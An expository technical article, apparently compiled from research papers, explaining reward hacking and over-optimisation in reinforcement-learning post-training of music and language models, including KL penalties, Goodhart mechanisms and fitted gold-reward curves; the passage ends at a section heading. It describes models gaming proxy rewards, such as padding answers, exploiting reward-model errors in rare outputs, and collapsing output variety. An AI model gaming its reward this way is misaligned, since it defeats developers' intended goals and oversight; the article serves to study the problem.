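# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning post-training of generative sequence models: causes, symptoms and measurement

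## How a sequence model is trained on a reward

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system increases the score it is trained to raise, but its outputs get no better, or get worse, by the standard its developers had in mind. It usually happens in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

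The same failure occurs in generative sequence models, which produce text, music, speech or computer code one small piece at a time. Such a model first learns from a large amount of existing material. Developers then often add a stage called post-training, in which reinforcement learning pushes the model towards outputs that score well. The score is a proxy reward, which only approximates true quality, meaning what the developers want from the outputs.

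One example is the model in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024), which adds chords to a melody as a musician plays it, without access to the notes still to come. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a successor in much the same way in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*.

### From songs to a policy

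A sequence model works with tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Both chord systems divide time into frames one sixteenth note long, and each frame has one melody token and one chord token. Each token either starts a note or chord or continues the current one, so a C major chord that lasts one beat takes one start token and three continuation tokens.

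Call the melody *x*, the chords *y*, and the chord token in frame *t* *y<sub>t</sub>*. For each frame the model gives a probability to every chord token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one, and the drawn token joins the history from which the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole accompaniment is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

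Here θ is the network's weights, and the terms after each vertical bar are the history up to that frame. These terms exclude the frame's own melody token, which makes live playing possible.

Pretraining fits the weights θ to existing songs. ReaLchords used Hooktheory, a crowdsourced collection of 38,000 melodies with their chords. At each frame, the training routine feeds in the song's real history and adjusts θ to raise the log-probability of the chord that came next. The trained model produces chords typical of the collection. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every action (the next token) in every situation (the tokens so far).

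### Why developers train on a score for the whole sequence

During pretraining, the history the model sees always comes from a real song. In use, the history contains the model's own earlier choices, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Finished songs contain few examples of a player recovering from a wrong chord. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that when their pretrained model's first few chords did not fit the melody, it continued its progression regardless of the melody. Training the model on sequences it has produced itself exposes it to these situations.

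Many of the qualities people want also depend on the whole piece, such as whether chords suit a tune or a song matches its description, and can be judged only over many frames. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning to a model that generates music from text. They argue that next-token prediction contains no knowledge of musicality that could steer the model towards appealing music. Scores for whole sequences are difficult to train on directly because the model draws every token at random, and ordinary gradient calculation cannot pass through those draws. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the score, not its derivative.

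### One training step

Each training step in the 2025 chord system starts with a batch of 384 melodies from the data set. The current policy accompanies each melody with a full chord sequence. A scoring routine then gives each pair of melody *x* and chords *y* a single number, *R(x, y)*.

Next comes the update. A raw score is hard to use by itself, because some melodies are easier to harmonise than others, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect. The difference is the advantage, *A*. The weights then move in the direction

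$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[ A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

which is the batch average of each sequence's advantage times the change in weights that would make that sequence more probable. Accompaniments that beat the baseline become more likely, and those that fall short become less likely. In the simplest version every chord in an accompaniment receives the same push, the weak chords in a good sequence along with the strong ones, and only averaging over many samples separates them. The update also works solely on sequences that the policy has produced. A way of scoring well, legitimate or not, has to turn up by chance before training can strengthen it.

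The step also penalizes the policy for drifting from a second, fixed model, called the reference model. The routine computes how probable the sampled chords are under the reference model and reduces the reward where the policy gives them a higher probability than the reference model does. The 2025 system was trained for 1,000 such updates.

### The objective

Put together, these parts amount to maximising

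$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

E is the average over melodies *x* from the data set *D* and accompaniments *y* from the current policy π<sub>θ</sub>. *R* is the proxy reward, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model. *D<sub>KL</sub>* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It equals the average of log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The whole second term is the KL penalty.

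The divergence penalty discourages monotonous output much less than it discourages output that is improbable under the reference model. Suppose that in some frame the reference model gives C major a probability of 0.3, and the trained policy gives it 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other chords in their old proportions. The divergence in that frame is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79 nats. If the policy always plays C major, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. If it always played a chord with a reference probability of one in a million, the divergence would be nearly 14 nats.

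The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. When β is zero, only the reward counts, and when it is very large, the policy barely moves from the reference model. Values from different projects are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the reward. For example, the 2025 chord system used 0.001, while *DeepSeekMath* (2024), on a language model for mathematics, reports 0.04.

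The reference model is usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The chord systems instead use a reference model that takes the complete melody as input, so the penalty passes some of that model's foresight to the policy. Wu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the pretrained live model does not work well as the reference. They also added an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several chords.

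### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and in whether the model changes at all. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, trains a second network, the value network, to predict the expected score. It takes several gradient steps on each batch, and it removes the incentive to move the ratio of a token's new to its old probability outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks that band gave an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit on the update. (The band limits how far a single update goes; total drift over a run is the business of the KL penalty.)

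Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value network. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), omitting the value network saves memory because the hardware has to hold only two copies of the model, the policy and the reference model.

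Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and uses no separate reward model. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* compares with GRPO, the pairs come from the starting model and are not updated as the policy changes.

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* outputs from the model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact formula for the resulting KL divergence from the original model, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

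### Where the reward comes from

The reward often comes from a model of human preference, a network that developers train on people's choices between two outputs. Cideron and colleagues collected 300,000 pairs of 20-second clips from a public music generator, where users heard two clips for the same prompt and marked the one they preferred. They trained a network to score each clip so that the difference between two clips' scores predicts which one people will choose. On pairs outside its training data, the network picked the users' favourite 60% of the time. The researchers' own preferences matched the users' at the same rate on a sample of 156 pairs, so much of the network's error probably comes from differences in musical taste.

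Other networks predict a single quality. MusicRL had three raters grade each clip's acoustic quality from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore its musical merit, and trained a network to predict the average grade.

Self-supervised match scores need no ratings. For the chord reward, Wu and colleagues used melodies and chords from the same song as true pairs, and melodies with chords from a different song as false pairs. One network encodes the melody and chords separately and returns the cosine similarity of the two codes. Another takes the pair together and returns the probability that it is real. In a 2024 listening test, these scores closely tracked musicians' preferences. However, the networks are trained only to distinguish a song's own chords from another song's, which does not require judging whether an accompaniment is interesting.

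Finally, the reward can come from programmatic checks, which are rules that a program applies to the output. For code, these are unit tests, which run a function and compare its results with the correct ones. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known answer. The 2025 chord system subtracts reward for malformed output, for stopping before the melody does, for silence in more than 4% of frames while the melody is sounding, and for more than four repeats of a chord in a row. Speech developers use transcription error, which counts the differences between the intended text and a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio. The count is exact, but the recogniser is itself a trained network and makes errors.

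Developers often add such scores together. The 2025 chord system sums its match scores, rule penalties and a realism term, all weighted equally.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve true quality. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which further gains in the proxy reward lower true quality. Detecting that stage requires measuring true quality, which is very expensive to do with human judges, so Gao and colleagues used the score of one large reward model, the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They then trained other reward models on its labels to serve as proxies.

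Reward hacking and over-optimisation overlap, but the first can occur without the second. For example, a chord policy may learn to end every phrase on a chord that the scorer overrates. This is reward hacking, but it is not yet over-optimisation if the policy's playing is still improving overall.

If the proxy reward does not rise during a run, optimisation has failed, whatever the outputs sound like. GRPO can stall in this way. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all or none of a group's outputs solve the problem, every advantage is zero and only the KL term still moves the weights. Fixing such a run requires changing the optimiser or the choice of prompts, and a stricter reward could make it worse. A rising reward can mean either success or reward hacking, and only a separate measure of quality can distinguish them.

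Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a property of the reward itself, prior to any training. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preferences, though it sometimes produces a tie where the owner has a preference. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

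The harmless case depends on the robot having only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose their actions with probabilities, as sequence models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. By this standard, practically every reward in use is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy misranks.

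*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Under this definition, a chord policy that had grown dull would not count as reward hacking if listeners on balance still preferred it to the pretrained model.

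Authors also use "reward hacking" for two different symptoms, sometimes within one paper. Wu and colleagues (2025) apply it both to poor outputs that exploit a reward model's errors to get a high score and to musical accompaniment that is highly harmonic but simple and repetitive. In the first case, the reward model mismeasures what it is meant to measure. In the second, the score may well be accurate, since the repetitive chords do fit the melody, but the reward gives too little weight to variety. A more accurate reward model for harmony would prevent the first symptom but not diversity collapse, the large fall in the variety of a model's outputs.

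## Why optimising a reward finds its errors

A reward model can score ordinary outputs accurately on average and still mislead training, because training favours high-scoring outputs, and overrated outputs are more common among these than among outputs in general. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the adage: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

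### Selection on noise

Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. Call true quality *X* and the error *Z*, and let both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Gao and colleagues prove that among outputs with proxy score *c*, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] \;=\; c\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

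A high proxy score can come from high quality or from a lucky error, and the formula divides the score between them in proportion to their variances. If quality has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, an output with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true quality of 3 × 1/1.5, or 2, and an expected error of 1. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

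With these variances, best-of-*n* sampling from 100 outputs selects one with an average proxy score of about 3.1 and an average true quality of about 2.0. With 10,000 outputs, the averages are about 4.7 and 3.1. A perfect scorer would have selected outputs with average true qualities of about 2.5 and 3.9. Noise therefore slows improvement and makes the proxy overestimate quality by a growing amount. It cannot reverse the improvement, because the fraction in the formula is the same positive number at every score, so each extra point of proxy reward still adds two thirds of a point of true quality on average. Gao and colleagues saw true quality eventually fall in their experiments, and they infer that well-behaved noise was not the only cause.

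Whether picking the highest-scoring output reliably finds a good one depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. Suppose a scorer is exact except that it adds 10 points to one output in 1,000, at random. The best-scoring of 100 outputs then has an average true quality of about 2.3. For the best of 1,000, the average drops to about 1.4, because 1,000 outputs usually include an overrated one, which gets the top score whatever its quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a more general result. Normally distributed error has only a weak effect, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs.

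*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the quality of selected outputs changes as the minimum score for selection rises, where the score is the sum of quality and error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would. When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back towards the average of all outputs, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error and ordinary quality. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, average quality keeps rising.

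Optimisation can also fail when the size of a scorer's errors depends on the quality of the output. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and none of the distributions is heavy-tailed. Yet beyond a certain point, a very high score almost always belongs to a middling output with a large positive error, so stricter selection stops finding better outputs.

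### Leaving the data behind the reward model

The ratings used to train a reward model cover a limited set of outputs, often from an early version of the policy, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores whatever the policy produces. The update uses only the score, so it doesn't account for how much a new output differs from the rated ones. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for cases where selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares selection on noise to interpolation, or estimating between known points, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation beyond them.

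Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate how optimising a reward finds its errors. To put numbers on their example, suppose the true quality of an answer of *x* hundred words is *x* − 0.1*x*², which rises up to 500 words and then falls. If raters see only answers of up to 100 words, a reward model that scores answers as 0.9*x* matches true quality to within 0.025 on that range. Testing it on more answers of up to 100 words would not expose the problem. At 500 words, however, it gives a score of 4.5 when true quality is 2.5, and at 1,000 words it gives 9 when true quality is zero.

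In this example the reward model is too simple, and its error happens to be small wherever there are data. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the relation itself changes, such as a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for, which more readings from calm days would not reveal.

When the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data, true quality can stop improving and start to fall, which well-behaved noise alone cannot cause. Gao and colleagues expect this shift to be the main reason true quality fell in their experiments. They also recommend collecting new ratings on the policy's current outputs during training, so that the data covers what the policy now produces, though this does not remove ordinary noise.

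### Features that accompany quality without causing it

Raters prefer informative answers, which tend to be longer, so length predicts their preferences. A reward model can therefore score answers by length without measuring how informative they are.

Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its informativeness and its wordiness, which are independent and each have variance 1, and its quality is its informativeness alone. By the noise formula, an answer picked because it happens to be 2 units longer than average has an expected quality 1 unit above average, but padding an average answer by 2 units does not improve its quality.

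Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal Goodhart" only for cases like the padding, where someone intervenes in a system and so breaks the link between measure and goal. One of their examples is a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them anything. They class the failure as regressional or extremal if someone only selects on a feature that shares a cause with quality. Gao and colleagues also call the selection case "causal", and expect it to look much like noise in their experiments.

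The distinction is useful for sequence models. Best-of-*n* sampling only chooses among answers the model would have produced anyway, so when it picks longer answers, they are still longer partly because they have more content. Reinforcement learning can make padding itself more likely once some padded answers have been sampled and scored well.

### Qualities the reward leaves out

A reward can be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something people want. Optimising the reward lowers the omitted quality when that quality competes with the measured ones. If it is unrelated to them, it stays near its old level on average, and the omission acts like noise.

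Suppose a model writes 100-word summaries and divides the words between stating facts and explaining them. Let true quality be the square root of the number of fact words plus the square root of the number of explanation words, so that each extra word of either kind adds less than the one before. An even split gives a quality of 14.1. If the reward counts only the facts term, moving from an even split to all facts raises the reward from 7.1 to 10 but lowers true quality from 14.1 to 10. Chord accompaniment can involve a similar trade-off between harmony and variety, since one safe chord may suit many melody notes.

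Skalse and colleagues cite a general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under suitable assumptions, maximising a proxy that covers only some of the relevant features can push the true reward arbitrarily low. The result applies where each further increase in a feature adds less value and requires giving up more of the others. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, an omitted cause of quality counts as regressional Goodhart if it behaves like ordinary error and as extremal Goodhart if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues group such omissions with extremal Goodhart.

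Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that their results might not carry over to models that can. But none of the failures described above requires a strategy, because training strengthens whatever scored well in the samples, including outputs that scored well by accident.

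### When two rewards can never come apart

Skalse and colleagues proved that reversals of this kind are impossible only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes at least one policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to it.

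The proof uses linearity. A policy's value under a reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward times how often the policy takes that action in that situation. The values under the two rewards are therefore linear functions of the same frequencies. Unless these functions increase in exactly the same direction, some change in the frequencies raises one value and lowers the other. If the set of policies is open, it includes policies that make a small change of this kind.

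A sequence model's policy is always a mixture of outputs, so a proxy reward can rank every single output correctly and still rank two policies wrongly. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. One policy always produces B, and another produces A 55% of the time and C otherwise. The first policy has the higher expected proxy reward, 0.6 against 0.55, but the second has the higher expected true reward, 0.55 against 0.5.

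Restricting the comparison to policies with near-maximum reward, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because each of those sets also contains an open set. For a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a proxy that never reverses the true ranking, although it neither copies that ranking nor gives every policy the same value. Whether a particular proxy qualifies can depend on small differences in the true rewards. If the cleaning robot's three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts each room as 1 never reverses the owner's preferences. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly prefers cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the third alone.

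In practice, the theorem means that a proxy is safe to maximise without limit only if it reproduces the true reward's whole ranking, however accurate it is otherwise. The theorem doesn't show how large the reversals are or how likely training is to reach them. In the example with A, B and C, the loss from the mistake is only 0.05. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

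The theorem also does not strictly cover neural networks. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible token histories, so the policies it can represent are a small subset of all policies and contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues use two examples to show that some infinite sets of this kind allow a harmless simplification and others do not. But a reward is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, and a network that can represent the two policies in the A, B and C example already has such a pair. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

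### The optimum under a KL penalty

The usual limit on optimisation is the KL penalty, and the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula. The derivation here follows *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

Since *R(y)* equals β log *e*<sup>R(y)/β</sup>, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

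$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms below the line do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, *Z*, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Because *Z* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, the objective is highest when the policy equals π\*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and *e*<sup>R/β</sup> as the evidence.

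At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs is their ratio under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). The rewards therefore affect this ratio only through their difference relative to β. The table shows the optimum for two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

| β | Share of the output with reward 1.0 | Share of the output with reward 0.9 | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
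|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.69 |

At β = 0.01, dropping the second output raises the average reward by 0.05 and increases the penalty by 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum is unique and gives every output of the reference model nonzero probability, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is only formal, because in this example a user would see the second output about once in 22,000 attempts.

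At the 2025 chord system's β of 0.001, the optimum favours one of two otherwise equally likely accompaniments by about a thousand to one if its reward is only 0.007 higher. The trained system may not have got that close to the optimum, since it had only 1,000 updates and an entropy bonus, but the formula shows the direction in which the reward and the KL penalty pushed it.

### Why variety can vanish under a correct reward

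This can happen even when the reward is correct. In the example with two outputs, the one with the higher score really is better. But the objective averages the scores of individual outputs, so no choice of scores can give a mixture of two outputs a higher value than both of them, even if listeners would like to hear both. Variety is a property of a set of outputs, and a reward that scores each output separately can at most give two outputs equal scores, which leaves their proportions to the reference model.

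Korbak and colleagues also argue that, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would produce only the highest-scoring sequence, or only those tied for the top, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. They argue that a model's spread over outputs matters even in translation and summarisation, where one might want only the best output, because the spread also measures the model's uncertainty and the single most probable output is often poor.

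Authors disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the penalised objective itself tends to specify a concentrated distribution. Both positions are compatible with the formula. The larger β is relative to the differences in reward, the more of the reference model's variety the optimum keeps. If two correct solutions earn the same reward but the reference model produces one nine times as often as the other, the optimum keeps that nine-to-one ratio at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a modified objective that covers all high-reward outputs, and they report better diversity and performance in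 language models and in models that generate chemical compounds.

The direction of the divergence contributes to the problem. *CoDMD* (2026), on video generation, considers a reference distribution made of separate groups of outputs. It proves that if a model keeps just one group, with its internal proportions intact, the divergence is exactly −log of that group's share, and it does not directly penalise the missing groups. If a music model writes in ten equally common styles, abandoning nine of them produces a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats per song. By comparison, a drift of just 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connect this kind of divergence with a common result of training on checkable answers, where a model becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in at least one of several attempts.

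*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the averaging of rewards. A KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, so β needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that rare outcomes count for more. At the optimum, probabilities are proportional to rewards, so outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 occur in a ratio of about 53 to 47. Mediocre outputs also survive, since an output with a reward of 0.5 is still half as likely as one with a reward of 1.0.

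### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty works well against outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. Suppose a string of nonsense has a reference probability of *e*<sup>−50</sup>, and an ordinary output has one of *e*<sup>−10</sup>. The optimal policy makes them equally likely only if the nonsense earns 40β more reward, which is 4 points at β = 0.1. If rewards never differ by that much, the nonsense stays rare.

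A limit on the divergence also limits how much average quality can change. Suppose true quality under the reference model follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then, by an inequality used in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a policy within *K* nats of the reference can raise or lower average quality by at most σ√(2*K*). Within 2 nats, average quality can be at most two standard deviations worse than the reference model's.

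Aouad and colleagues relate a sensible value for this limit on divergence to the amount of preference data. In their model, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and give no information about any others. This caps the possible gain at σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)), where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and a *p* of 0.001, the logarithm is about 5.3, so allowing more than about 5.3 nats of divergence doesn't raise the cap and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this figure by only about 2.3 nats. The model treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model generalises between similar responses, so these numbers are not recommended settings. The slow, logarithmic growth is the more useful result, and Aouad and colleagues found that it closely fitted their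 experiments.

The KL penalty is much weaker against small, well-aimed changes. Gao and colleagues note that such changes can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Suppose the reference model ends 5% of its answers with a confident summary, and the reward model overrates that ending. A policy that adds it to every answer and is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. In a 500-token answer, that is 0.006 nats per token. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 points of reward, so the change improves the penalised objective whenever the reward model overrates the ending by more than that. A useful change that was equally rare would incur the same penalty, because the divergence depends only on probabilities.

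A policy can also exploit an error in only a small share of its answers. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reference model produces an output with probability *q*, and the policy produces it with a much higher but still small probability α, the divergence is about α log(α/*q*). An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million, used in 1% of answers, adds less than 0.1 nats of divergence. If the exploit scores 100 points above average, it raises the average reward by one point.

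Such exploits are hard to spot in the total divergence. In a simulation, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares a normal distribution with a policy that places 5% of its probability on an invented cluster six standard deviations away. If the rest of the policy has moved by two standard deviations for harmless reasons, the divergence is 2.62 nats with the cluster and 2.00 without it. A developer who sees only the total cannot tell whether the extra 0.62 nats came from the cluster or from a little extra harmless drift.

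Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero. It does this by producing ever more extreme outputs ever more rarely, and its true quality ends up no better than the reference model's. The proof shows that such policies exist, but whether training would find one depends on how the optimisation proceeds. They cannot exist if the reward has an upper bound.

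Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for such tails. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it does not rule out worse cases.

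Kwa and colleagues' theory predicts that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, and that the outputs a reward model overrates most may have features people actively dislike.

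## How far a reward can be optimised before quality falls

Theory predicts that optimising an imperfect reward too far can lower quality, but not at what point this happens. Gao and colleagues looked for that point by tracking the gold reward during optimisation, and many later experiments follow their design.

### A reward model in place of the raters

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and collected 100,000 such comparisons. They set aside a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* sampling or PPO, and tracked the proxy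 and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it chose a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and from 30,000 it chose a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and only the average over many prompts forms a smooth curve.

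### The fitted curves and their peaks

On average, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient *a* governs the early gain, and *b* governs how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and on the method, so their values differ between best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated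 worse, and it probably fails for very small changes to the policy because its slope is infinite at *d* = 0.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, and for reinforcement learning it is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, which gives

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{a}{2b}\qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\,a/b-1}$$

Putting these values back into the formulas gives the height of each peak, *a*²/(4*b*) for best-of-*n* and *b* *e*<sup>a/b−1</sup> for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper labels *a*/(2*b*) as the maximum score, but it is the position of the peak.)

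Suppose, with invented coefficients, that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 for best-of-*n*. The gold reward then peaks at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 6.25 gives about 1,400 samples. The gold reward is 1.25 at this peak, compared with 0.99 at 16 samples and 1.16 at 60,000. It returns to zero only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With coefficients like these, a developer gets most of the benefit from a few dozen samples, and drawing too many wastes computation more than it damages quality.

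The peak for reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to small errors in the fit, because the ratio *a*/*b* sits in an exponent. Again with invented numbers, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4 put the peak at 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.79. If *b* is 0.5 instead, the peak is at 7.4 nats, just over a third as far, and the gold reward there is 1.36. A developer who estimated *b* as 0.4 when it was really 0.5 would train to 20 nats and end up with a gold reward of 1.12.

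### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

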